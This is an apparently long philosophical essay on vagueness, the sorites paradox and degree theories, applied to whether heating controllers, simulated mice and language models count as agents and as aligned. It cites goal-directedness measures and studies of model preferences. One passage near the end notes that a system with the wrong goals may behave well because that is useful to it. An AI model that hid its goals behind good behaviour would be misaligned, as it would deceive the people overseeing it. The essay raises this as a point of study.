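The obvious response is to deny the induction step. But if it is false that every machine satisfies "if machine *n* is not an agent, then machine *n*+1 is not an agent", some machine must fail to satisfy it. In classical logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "for some", this gives:

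¬∀*n* (¬*A*(*n*) → ¬*A*(*n*+1)) is equivalent to ∃*n* (¬*A*(*n*) ∧ *A*(*n*+1))

The right-hand side is the conclusion of the line-drawing form. So anyone who denies the induction step and keeps classical logic has to accept that there is a last non-agent. If that is machine 2,413, where *k* is 0.412, then raising *k* to 0.413 would produce an agent.

This is hard to believe, but the induction step has a problem even apart from the paradox. The logician George Boolos made this point in *Zooming down the slippery slope* (1991). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the claim that anyone who is a child on one day is still a child on the next. That claim implies plausible conditionals about consecutive days, but also that someone who is a child at one day old is still a child at 36,500 days old, or almost a hundred years. For our row, the induction step implies that if the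 plain thermostat is not an agent, neither is the energy buyer. Anyone who is sure that the thermostat is not an agent and that the energy buyer is one already has a reason to reject the induction step.

We can reach the same conclusion without thousands of inferences. Two conditionals about neighbours combine into one that covers two steps: if machine *n* is not an agent, neither is machine *n*+2. Because the induction step is general, this holds for every *n* for which there is a machine *n*+2, so we can combine two of these conditionals to cover four steps, then eight, and so on. Twelve doublings cover 4,096 steps, and six more combinations give a conditional that covers all 6,000. The number of inferences in the original chain therefore can't be what is wrong with it.

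Boolos was puzzled that people overlook such clear counterexamples. One explanation is that we hear the induction step as a generic statement, like "people have ten toes", which remains true even though a few people have eleven. "A tiny change doesn't turn a device into an agent" may well be true in this sense, but the argument needs it to hold without exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this explanation as plausible for newcomers but less so for Boolos's own students, because he kept reminding them that the step allowed no exceptions and the paradox still seemed unresolved.

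### Whether the row contains a real jump

So far we have assumed that every step is trivial, but for some words this is false. If we warm a block of ice by a thousandth of a degree at a time, it will eventually pass its melting point, and nobody thinks this makes "liquid" paradoxical. Adding a model of the world or the ability to plan might similarly be the step at which "agent" begins to apply.

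Several accounts of agency suggest that the row does break somewhere. Abel and colleagues start from a definition on which a system must meet all four conditions to have any agency, and Ferreira takes the same view of his five elements. The table by Miehling and colleagues lists the thermostat's model of how actions lead to outcomes as "none". The predictive controller is the first machine in our row with an explicit model of this kind, so the row may break there.

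But the formula for that controller makes the break hard to find. The forecast has no influence on the heating when *k* is 0 and a tiny influence when *k* is 0.001. If any influence is enough for agency, the boundary is sharp, but it separates two machines that behave almost identically. If the influence has to be substantial, we need to know how substantial, and the sorites argument recurs for values of *k* between 0 and 1. Ferreira's requirement that each element be present "at least in part" doesn't settle this.

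Models can also grow in small steps, which is a problem for the view that having a model is what matters, even if the machine makes little use of it. A rule that adds half a degree when it is windy outside is barely a model of the building. Engineers can then account for the sun, the thickness of the walls, the open windows and the habits of the people inside, and it isn't obvious which addition turns a collection of rules into a model.

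Longin proposes a scale with separate levels, each with its own criteria. One intermediate level requires a system to link the movements of objects to goals. If agency has such levels, a row like ours might contain several jumps. But a system can link movements to goals in one case out of a hundred or in ninety-nine, and the criterion doesn't specify how often is enough, so even distinct levels can have unclear boundaries.

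The weakest point in our row is the introduction of the language model. The table introduces it gradually, by letting its plans settle a growing share of the decisions. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes and the plans settle one in a thousand, they settle one about every three and a half days. A critic could say that this system is a simple controller connected to a complete but usually idle planner, and that the idleness doesn't make it a borderline agent, just as somebody who works one day a year is still an agent on the other days. I think the critic is right about this mixture.

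At this point the series therefore needs a different kind of intermediate case, such as the successive versions of the language model during training, as many small adjustments turned random numbers into a planner. We would have to measure whether its abilities grew smoothly or in jumps.

Even a real jump between two machines removes the vagueness only if the first is clearly not an agent and the second clearly is. Suppose the habit-learning thermostat and the predictive controller are both borderline cases. A jump between them would block the argument from one end of the row to the other, but it would leave borderline agents on both sides.

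### Agency with several components

A different objection is that the machines don't form a line. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Chai and Railton picture each agent as a point in a space with a dimension for each capacity, because they think the higher levels of agency are hard to rank on a single scale. A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic form of agency. A robot vacuum that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has enough of the capacities to deserve "some title to being an agent".

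In our series, learning comes before forecasting, but an engineer could add them in the opposite order. The first order produces a machine that learns habits but can't forecast, and the second produces one that forecasts from a fixed model without learning. It is hard to say which is closer to being an agent.

Miehling and colleagues' table comparing five systems has a similar difficulty. Its grades for actions, outcome models and adaptation put the five in a line, from lowest to highest: thermostat, language model, autonomous car, robotic gripper, human. The gripper ranks above the language model because it models the effects of its own actions and updates its own parameters. This is odd if the line measures agency in general, since the gripper can perform only a narrow range of tasks. The systems also form a line only because of the examples chosen. A system that updated its own parameters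 but modelled only correlations would rank neither above nor below the car.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) replaces the single scale with a partial order, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. It describes a system by the relations among its processes. One form of organisation ranks below another if the second keeps all the relations of the first and may add more. If each has a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks above the other.

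They use this approach to separate four conditions. A system is autonomous if it produces and maintains the constraints that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends towards states in which it can survive. It is an agent if it maintains a structure that adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. It is open-ended if it can also change the range of things that matter to it. These conditions build on one another in the biological cases they focus on, but elsewhere a system can meet one without another. For example, a machine that doesn't maintain itself can still pursue a goal its designer gave it.

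By this standard a thermostat's feedback is not agency, because people outside the system specify its sensors, its variables and what counts as success. Much the same seems true of the energy buyer, so the row may contain no agents in this sense. But the standard is mainly for living things, and it requires much more than having goals and acting on them.

The usual way to save the sorites argument is to vary one component and hold the others fixed. "Red" also depends on several things. We may be unable to say which of two patches is redder if they differ in hue, brightness and saturation, but we can keep brightness and saturation constant and change the hue from red to orange in small steps.

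For "agent", this works only if the chosen component is decisive. If we reduce the energy buyer's spending limit to zero, it is probably still an agent, but one that has to ask for money. But if Ferreira is right that an agent needs all five elements, gradually removing any one of them will turn a clear agent into a clear non-agent. If an agent only needs enough of the components taken together, we can reduce them all at once, each by a thousandth of its original amount at every step. The argument needs a path from a clear agent to a clear non-agent, which can exist even if no single scale ranks every machine.

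The partial order doesn't supply a sorites series by itself, because neighbouring forms of organisation differ by whole relations. But López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose measures with finer steps. Their Semantic Closure Index concerns "interpreters", the parts of a system that connect a signal to its effect. In a heating system, the relay that turns a sensor's signal into a burning boiler would be one. The index is:

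SCI = (weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains) / (weight of all its interpreters)

The weights reflect how much each interpreter matters to the system's survival. A system with a thousand equally important interpreters could go from 0 to 1 in a thousand steps by maintaining one more at each step. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't think any single measure is sufficient for agency, so the other conditions would already have to be in place.

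The objection therefore doesn't remove the paradox, but it is a problem for any theory that assigns a number to how true it is that a machine is an agent. If neither of two machines is closer to being an agent, it is unclear which should get the higher number, or why they should get the same one.

Proponents of the three theories of vagueness disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Degree theorists typically hold that some of the conditionals fall very slightly short of full truth, and that these shortfalls add up. Supervaluationists reject the induction step as false, although they don't hold that any particular conditional is false. Epistemicists hold that one particular conditional is false and that we cannot know which.

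## A simulated mouse of declining reliability: degree theories

A simulated mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It makes one move, towards the cheese or away from it. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese seems to want it, unlike one that moves at random. Mice that move towards the cheese 60, 70 or 80 per cent of the time fall in between.

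*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) uses this mouse to introduce a measure of how goal-directed a system is. A series of such mice is simpler than the row of heating controllers because the mice differ only in reliability, and we know exactly by how much. That makes them a good test for degree theories of vagueness, according to which "it is an agent" can be partly true.

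### How well the goal predicts the behaviour

The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like the agent-or-device test, it builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but it measures how much a goal helps us to predict behaviour. Suppose the goal is to get the cheese, which we score as +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. This doesn't yet predict anything, because a mouse can pursue a goal well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that a mouse could reach. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that reaches it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.)

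For a mouse with a single choice, this gives a family of model mice that differ in one number, β, the "rationality parameter". A model mouse moves towards the cheese with probability

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β)

If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. If β is ln 2, it goes the right way with probability 0.8, and this probability approaches 1 as β grows.

The last step is to find the model mouse that best predicts the real one, and to compare its predictions with those of pure chance. We score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, averaged over the possible outcomes. Chance gives each direction a probability of 1/2, so its score is −ln 2, or about −0.69. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the best model mouse does so with the same probability, and its score is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). The difference is the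 real mouse's MEG:

MEG = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first and then quickly. A mouse halfway between random and perfect, with *p* = 0.75, scores 0.13, less than a fifth of the maximum. Making the cheese twice as valuable does not change the score, and the score is always 0 for a goal that the mouse's moves cannot affect.

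MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it an extra square upwards. They took a program that always made the best move and had it choose at random some of the time. With 10% of its moves chosen at random, it scored 2.4 for the goal they had set. The score fell to 0.95 at 30% and 0.20 at 50%, and was close to 0 from 70% onwards.

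MEG is a better candidate for a degree of agency than the agent-or-device probability for the thermostat, because it depends on the mouse's whole pattern of behaviour and not on how long someone has watched the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a continuous score to a yes-or-no verdict partly because it suits Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. But they use the score to measure how goal-directed a system is, and do not claim that it measures how true it is that the system is an agent.

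### Degrees of truth

In the most popular kind of degree theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every real number from 0 to 1 is a degree of truth. The value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. If *v*(*P*) is the degree to which *P* is true, the usual rules are:

- *v*(not *P*) = 1 − *v*(*P*)
- *v*(*P* and *Q*) = the lower of *v*(*P*) and *v*(*Q*)
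- *v*(*P* or *Q*) = the higher of *v*(*P*) and *v*(*Q*)

For "if *P*, then *Q*", many degree theorists use a rule named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. The conditional is completely true if *Q* is at least as true as *P*. Otherwise it falls short of complete truth by exactly as much as *Q* falls short of *P*:

- *v*(if *P*, then *Q*) = 1 − *v*(*P*) + *v*(*Q*), when *v*(*Q*) is lower than *v*(*P*)

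When all the values are 0 or 1, these rules agree with classical logic.

Now take a row of 101 mice, numbered from 0 to 100. Mouse 0 always goes towards the cheese, each mouse is half a percentage point less reliable than the one before, and mouse 100 moves at random. Suppose that "mouse 0 is an agent" is completely true, "mouse 100 is an agent" is completely false, and the degree of truth drops by 0.01 at each step. (Someone may doubt that a mouse with one choice is ever a clear agent, since it is hardly more sophisticated than a thermostat. She can imagine a cleverer program whose reliability declines in the same way.)

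The sorites argument then has one completely true premise, "mouse 0 is an agent", and 100 conditionals of the form "if mouse *n* is an agent, then mouse *n*+1 is an agent". By Łukasiewicz's rule each conditional is true to degree 0.99, which is why none of them seems wrong. The first inference concludes that mouse 1 is an agent, which is true to degree 0.99. The second has two premises that are each true to degree 0.99, but its conclusion is true only to degree 0.98. Each further inference lowers the degree by another 0.01, so "mouse 100 is an agent" is true to degree 0.

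Whether modus ponens is valid on this account depends on what we require of a valid inference. If a valid inference only has to take completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, modus ponens is valid, and the problem is that the conditionals are not completely true. If the conclusion may never be less true than the least true premise, modus ponens is invalid, because it has just taken us from premises of 0.98 and 0.99 to a conclusion of 0.97. On either view, an argument from nearly true premises is fairly safe only if it is short.

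The induction step, "for every *n*, if mouse *n* is an agent, so is mouse *n*+1", works like one long "and" statement, so it is as true as its least true instance, 0.99. This result is attractive because nearly everyone finds the claim tempting. The result is less attractive for the line-drawing conclusion, "some mouse is an agent and the next is not". "Mouse 50 is an agent and mouse 51 is not" has two parts, true to 0.50 and 0.51, so the whole is true to 0.50. The line-drawing conclusion is therefore half true, even though every pair of neighbours is almost identical.

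### Verities

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, developed a different kind of degree theory. As Decock and Douven (2017) explain, she uses "verities", which are degrees of closeness to clear truth, and assumes that they obey the laws of probability. They aren't probabilities in the ordinary sense, because a verity of 0.5 doesn't mean that there is a hidden fact with an even chance of going either way. But the arithmetic is the same. In particular,

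verity of (*P* or *Q*) = verity of *P* + verity of *Q* − verity of (*P* and *Q*)

The verity of a compound therefore depends on how its parts are related as well as on their individual verities. "Mouse 50 is an agent" and "mouse 50 is not an agent" each have a verity of 0.50, but their conjunction has a verity of 0 because they exclude each other.

This changes the result for neighbouring mice. If a less reliable mouse is an agent, so is a more reliable one. The verity of "mouse 50 is an agent and mouse 51 is not" is therefore 0.50 − 0.49, or 0.01. There are 100 possible places for a line, each with a verity of 0.01, and because at most one can be correct, their verities can be added. "Some mouse is an agent and the next is not" therefore has a verity of 1. On the verity theory, it is clearly true that there is a line, but any claim that it falls between two particular mice is almost clearly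 false.

The sorites argument fails because small shortfalls from clear truth can add up across its premises, as uncertainties can in probability theory. There, the uncertainty of a classically valid argument's conclusion can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, but no larger. If we state each step of the sorites as "it is not the case that mouse *n* is an agent and mouse *n*+1 is not", each falls short of clear truth by 0.01, and 100 such shortfalls are enough to lower the conclusion's degree of truth to 0.

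An author is in a similar position when she is nearly sure of every sentence in her book but also nearly sure that the book contains a mistake. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, asks whether this comparison supports a degree theory of vagueness. The author could check her sentences and find the mistake, but we already know everything about the mice. Small doubts about facts therefore cannot be what adds up in their case, and the degree theorist still has to explain what the degrees measure.

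Decock and Douven point out that Edgington left open both this question and why verities should behave like probabilities. They treat our concepts as regions in a space and propose that verities come from how those concepts relate to one another. The chapter *Verities and truth-values* argues that verities compete with classical truth and falsity, because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles connecting the two. Edgington holds that they are two descriptions of the same phenomenon and do not compete.

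### The test sentences at degree one half

Suppose the specimen is mouse 50 and its owner wants it to get the cheese. Then its goal, so far as it has one, is clearly the one its owner wants it to have, as with the delivery robot. "It is an agent" is true to degree 0.5, and "its goals, so far as it has any, are the wanted ones" is true to degree 1. The table also shows a mouse for which "it is an agent" is true to degree 0.8.

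| Sentence | Usual rules, agency at 0.5 | Usual rules, agency at 0.8 | Verities, agency at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is aligned | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It is aligned or not aligned | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| It is aligned or misaligned | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It is neither aligned nor misaligned | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

By the usual rules, all four sentences are exactly half true of mouse 50. This fits poorly with how people would react to them. Many would accept "it is aligned or not aligned" without knowing anything about the mouse, but hesitate over "it is aligned". With verities, only "it is aligned or not aligned", the instance of excluded middle, is clearly true.

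In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Nicholas Smith keeps the usual rules but changes what counts as a valid inference. Williams (2011) sets out the definition in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of the book. A sentence is good enough to assert if it is true to a degree of at least 0.5, and good enough to use as a premise if it is true to a degree above 0.5. An inference is valid if its conclusion is good enough to assert whenever its premises are good enough to use. We may always assert "*P* or not *P*", since it is never true to a degree below 0.5, but we may never use "*P* and not *P*" as a premise, since it is never true to a degree above 0.5. In an ordinary logical language, the valid inferences are exactly the classical ones.

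Applied to mouse 50, this lets us assert all four sentences but use none of them as premises. Two of the four, "it is aligned" and "it is neither aligned nor misaligned", contradict each other. Williams objects more generally that Smith keeps the classical list of valid inferences but gives up much of its purpose. Smith also holds that if we know a sentence is half true, we should believe it to degree 0.5, so we should be only half confident that the mouse is aligned or not aligned. But we normally expect to be certain of anything that logic alone guarantees.

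### Can a MEG score be a degree of truth?

The degrees in the row of mice were stipulated. A measure such as MEG might let us determine them empirically, and then "this system is 0.28 an agent" would be an empirical finding rather than a stipulation.

The scores would first need a common scale. A mouse with one two-way choice can score at most 0.69, but a mouse that faces the same choice ten times can score up to 6.9. If the second mouse goes the right way eight times in ten, it scores 1.9, nearly three times as much as a perfect mouse with a single choice. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger problem gives more opportunity to find evidence of a goal. Dividing each score by its maximum removes this effect, so a mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time gets 0.28 whether it chooses once or ten times.

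But any other rescaling that keeps the mice in the same order would do as well. We could use 2*p* − 1, which also runs from 0 for the random mouse to 1 for the perfect one. The 80 per cent mouse then gets 0.6, so "it is an agent" is more true than "it is not an agent", whereas it is less true if we divide the score by its maximum. Nothing about the mouse gives us a reason to prefer either scale. The rules for "and" and "or" depend only on the order, since they pick the lower or the higher value, but the rules for "not" and "if" subtract one value from another, so they depend on the distances too.

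The figure of 0.99 for every conditional in the sorites argument also depends on using 2*p* − 1. If we divide MEG by its maximum instead, the first conditional has a degree of truth of about 0.95 and the last has one of more than 0.9999. Surprisingly, the largest loss of truth then occurs at the first step, from a mouse that never goes the wrong way to one that does so five times in a thousand.

#### The choice of variables

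The score also depends on what we suppose the goal to be about. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 with respect to the cheese but gets the maximum with respect to its position. In CliffWorld, the program that made a tenth of its choices at random scored 2.4 for the goal it was given and 26.1 when the researchers used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted its behaviour. Any program that never acts at random gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because we can invent a goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. They also warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right variable.

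This is an instance of what Abel and colleagues call frame-dependence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, when it should be a property of the system. A defender of MEG could avoid the objection by taking the highest score over all reasonable choices of variable. But "reasonable" is vague, so we would need a degree theory for it before we could calculate the degree to which a system is an agent.

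#### Jumps between similar programs

Smith calls a word *F* vague if it meets a condition he names Closeness: whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for being *F*, "the first is *F*" and "the second is *F*" are very similar in how true they are. Closeness is weaker than the tolerance principle because it allows a tiny change to make a tiny difference to the truth of "it is an agent", instead of none. This is enough to block the sorites argument and explain why it is tempting.

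MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical programs can get arbitrarily different MEG scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different places. For example, two programs might follow the same rule on every square of a maze except the first. One goes left, into a corridor with a hundred forks, and takes the branch with cheese at every fork. The other goes right, into a corridor with a hundred forks and no cheese. The first scores about 70 and the second less than 1, although the two would behave identically if placed in the same corridor.

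So a word whose degrees of truth followed MEG would violate Closeness. One could respond that the two programs are not similar in the relevant respects, since they behave very differently. But then the degree of agency would depend on a program's surroundings as well as the program itself, and moving the same program from one corridor to the other would make it less of an agent.

Another response is to give up Closeness. Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, describes a friend waiting for him at lunch, with no exact time agreed. "He's late" might be true to degree 0.6 just before a quarter past twelve and 0.8 just after, because people pay attention to the quarter-hour marks on a clock. "Late" is still vague, so the degree to which a vague word applies can jump. Weatherson also notes that Smith's definition excludes words such as "very" and "most", which seem vague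 but do not classify things, and that it relies on degrees of truth, which rival theorists reject. If epistemicists are right about "tall", the definition implies that "tall" isn't vague.

Weatherson's example weakens Closeness as a definition, but it is little help to MEG, because the jump in it occurs at a mark that speakers already treat as important, whereas nobody who uses the word "agent" has cared which corridor a program enters first.

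#### A mouse that flees the cheese

The formula for MEG gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is perfectly predictable from the hypothesis that the cheese matters to it, so it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the behaviour is an accident. But if the owner wants the mouse to get the cheese, the mouse that finds it is aligned and the mouse that runs away is as misaligned as a mouse with one choice can be, so a degree of agency is not a degree of alignment.

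They mention a variant that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. With the owner's wishes as the goal, the fleeing mouse scores −0.69, the random mouse 0, and the mouse that always succeeds 0.69. These scores don't form a scale from misaligned to aligned, though they look like one, because the mouse that always goes left also scores 0. That mouse may have a firm goal unrelated to its owner's, in which case it is misaligned, while the random mouse is neither aligned nor misaligned.

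Even a high positive score would not be reliable evidence about a more capable system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems improve, because a system with the wrong goals may find it useful to behave well.

#### Later criticisms and other scales

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the most direct criticism of MEG. Some of its objections are variations on the mouse example. Suppose there is no cheese in the grid, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The paper argues that we can't then distinguish random behaviour from pursuing the goal, because all behaviour does equally well. MEG gives every mouse a score of 0 in these cases. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since moves that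 make no difference to the outcome can't show that the mouse wants it. It is much less plausible for a measure of agency, because a hungry mouse still wants cheese when there is none.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the exact content of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. In the original grid, all these goals lead to the same moves and get the same score, but which one the mouse has could matter a great deal to the owner. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

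MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that looking inside a system might eventually work better than studying its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this idea. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, although a network that sorts points into two groups is very different from an agent with a goal.

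A mouse can also fail to reach the cheese because it has a poor sense of direction, and MEG does not distinguish this from a lack of interest. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that does. The method first estimates a system's capabilities in controlled conditions, then compares its behaviour on a task with the best those capabilities allow. A mouse that can go the right way only 80 per cent of the time, and does so, would count as fully committed to the cheese.

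Other proposed scales measure different properties. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) measures a system's degree of agency by its distance from an ideal agent that sustains itself by balancing curiosity with gaining power over its surroundings. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes levels based on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. A perfectly reliable mouse with one choice gets the highest possible MEG score, but it would presumably score badly on both of these scales, because it explores nothing and has no later moment to be committed to. If each scale supplied degrees of truth, "the mouse is an agent" would be completely true on MEG and nearly false on the other two. This looks less like a measurement problem than like the earlier disagreement over which definition of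 agency to use.

### Lost connections

A degree theorist doesn't have to rely on MEG or any other measure, because she can say that statements about borderline agents have degrees of truth even if no instrument will ever measure them. But there are also objections to the degrees themselves.

The philosopher Kit Fine argued in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) that borderline statements can have logical ties, which he called penumbral connections. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and pink, it is unclear whether it is red and unclear whether it is pink, but it is clearly not both. The usual rules make "it is red and it is pink" half true. They give the same result for "it is red and it is red", which really is as unclear as "it is red". No rule that uses only the degrees of truth of the two parts can give different answers here, because in both sentences each part is true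 to degree 0.5.

"Aligned" and "misaligned" are connected in the same way. Suppose that, for some system, "it is an agent" and "its goals are the wanted ones" are both half true. By the usual rules, "it is aligned" and "it is misaligned" are then both half true, and so is "it is aligned and misaligned", although by definition nothing can be both. The problem doesn't arise for mouse 50, because its goals clearly match, so "it is misaligned" is completely false.

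Degree theories preserve some connections between vague statements. "If it is aligned, it is an agent" is completely true, since "it is an agent" can never be less true than "it is aligned". But "either it isn't aligned or it is an agent", which seems equivalent, is only half true of mouse 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection about hedging. If a man is borderline tall, we can't sincerely assert that he is tall or that he is of average height, but we can assert that he is one or the other. Degree theories can't explain why the hedged claim is so much safer to assert, because they make an "or" statement no truer than its truer half.

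Degree theorists can reply by using a second "and" and a second "or" from Łukasiewicz's logic. The value of this "and" is the sum of the two degrees minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The value of this "or" is the sum of the two degrees, up to a maximum of 1. With these, "aligned and misaligned" is completely false of the doubly unclear system, and "aligned or not aligned" is completely true. But "it is an agent and it is an agent" is then completely false as well. And if "the mouse is an agent" and "the room is warm" are each half true, "the mouse is an agent or the room is warm" is completely true, although the two are unrelated. The theorist would have to choose the right "and" or "or" for each sentence, and it is hard to see how she could do so without already knowing which statements exclude each other.

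She can also accept the result, since people do say that a borderline case both is and isn't so. Williams finds it implausible that a contradiction could deserve any confidence, and recommends degrees that depend on the share of acceptable sharp meanings on which a sentence is true. These degrees behave like verities and keep the connections. Supervaluationists also keep the connections, using the sharp meanings without the degrees.

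### False precision and the line at exactly 1

It also seems absurd that a sentence about a borderline agent should be true to degree 0.412 and not 0.413. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the phrase "artificial precision" to a 1979 paper in which the philosopher Susan Haack criticised fuzzy logic. Mark Sainsbury made a related complaint, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A theory with a single sharp line between true and false seems wrong, and a degree theory replaces that line with infinitely many, one for every degree.

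The encyclopedia offers degree theorists a reply. One straight line is a bad model of a circle, and two or three are not much better, but a polygon with a great many sides is a good one. Likewise, a range of exact degrees may be a useful model of vagueness even if no single degree is real. The mouse example suggests a limit to this defence. We can measure how far a polygon is from the circle it approximates. But although we know the 80 per cent mouse's reliability exactly, we cannot say whether 0.28 or 0.6 is the better approximation, because there is no independent degree to compare them with.

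Degree theories have particular trouble with the line between complete truth and everything below it. If we divide MEG by its maximum, "it is an agent" is completely true only of a mouse that never makes a mistake. A mouse that goes wrong once in a million tries falls just short, though it seems as clear a case of an agent as the perfect mouse. We could instead count every mouse above 95 per cent as completely an agent, but that puts a sharp boundary between the clear agents and the borderline ones, which is no easier to believe in than a sharp boundary between agents and non-agents.

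According to Williams, Smith answers that our use of a language allows many acceptable assignments of degrees, which put the boundaries in different places, and that no single one is correct. The 80 per cent mouse could be an agent to degree 0.28 on some of them and to degree 0.6 on others. This removes the false precision, since nobody has to defend a particular number. It also deals with the line at exactly 1, provided that "acceptable" doesn't have a blurred boundary itself. Smith says that it is unsettled which assignments are acceptable but that this isn't vagueness. Williams doubts that the theory can avoid vague words so easily, because textbook theories of meaning use ordinary vague vocabulary to describe what words refer to.

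Once we have a cloud of assignments, it is less obvious why each one should contain degrees. We could instead use a cloud of sharp boundaries, one at 80 per cent reliability, another at 81, and so on. Smith prefers degrees because each sharp boundary makes the truth of "it is an agent" jump from 1 to 0 between two mice that hardly differ, while on each of his assignments it declines smoothly. That is an advantage if Closeness is part of what makes a word vague. If Weatherson is right that truth can jump in this way even when a word is vague, the smooth decline matters much less, and sharp boundaries have the advantage that "aligned and misaligned" is false on every one of them.

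## A language model without settled goals: supervaluationism

We knew exactly how reliable each simulated mouse was and were unsure only what to call it. People who argue about whether a chatbot is an agent may also agree about everything it does but disagree about what an agent has to be. Supervaluationists base their theory of vagueness on this kind of disagreement. They consider every acceptable way of making a vague word exact and ask what is true on all of them.

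Our example is a language model at two stages of its training. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text to predict which word, or part of a word, comes next. At this stage, it continues the text it is given, whether that is the start of a recipe or of a threat. The developers then train it further, with sample answers and feedback, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. We call the model the text predictor before this further training and the chat assistant afterwards.

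### Evidence for and against stable preferences

It is hard to find out what a text predictor prefers, if it prefers anything. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three such models, given multiple-choice questions, picked the first option at least 94.9 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that they preferred what that option described, or that they had no preferences. Nobody had trained them to answer in the required format, so the researchers declined to interpret the answers as values.

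Text predictors do have biases, however. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied ten reward models, which developers make from existing language models and use to score another model's answers during its further training. Reward models made from Meta's Llama models favoured words related to what psychologists call agency, while those made from Google's Gemma models favoured words related to "communion", or connection with others. The difference remained when the training data and method were identical, and Christian traced it to the original text predictors. Something like a value can therefore exist before a model becomes an assistant, but a tendency to assign some words a higher probability than others is much less than a goal.

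The evidence about assistants is richer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start work on the one it chose. Some pairs were a short and a long version of the same task. The models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them preferred the kind of abstract question that leads to the text they write when they can write anything. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically large enough to predict its choice between them 97 per cent of the time.

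Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's preferences were circular, as when it chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models had circular preferences less often, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of circularity. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for a set of workplace tasks, and the −0.25 could easily be due to chance.

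Some evidence suggests that such choices have a common internal cause. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of internal activity in two assistants that tracked which tasks they would choose. In one, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the choices. But the pattern also predicted and controlled the model's choices when the researchers told it to play an "evil" character with preferences opposite to the assistant's. So the pattern may represent what the current character prefers, and it is debatable whether that is a preference of the model.

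Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give the best reason to doubt that these preferences work like goals. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won an imaginary competition, and had them write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for it. The outcome was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

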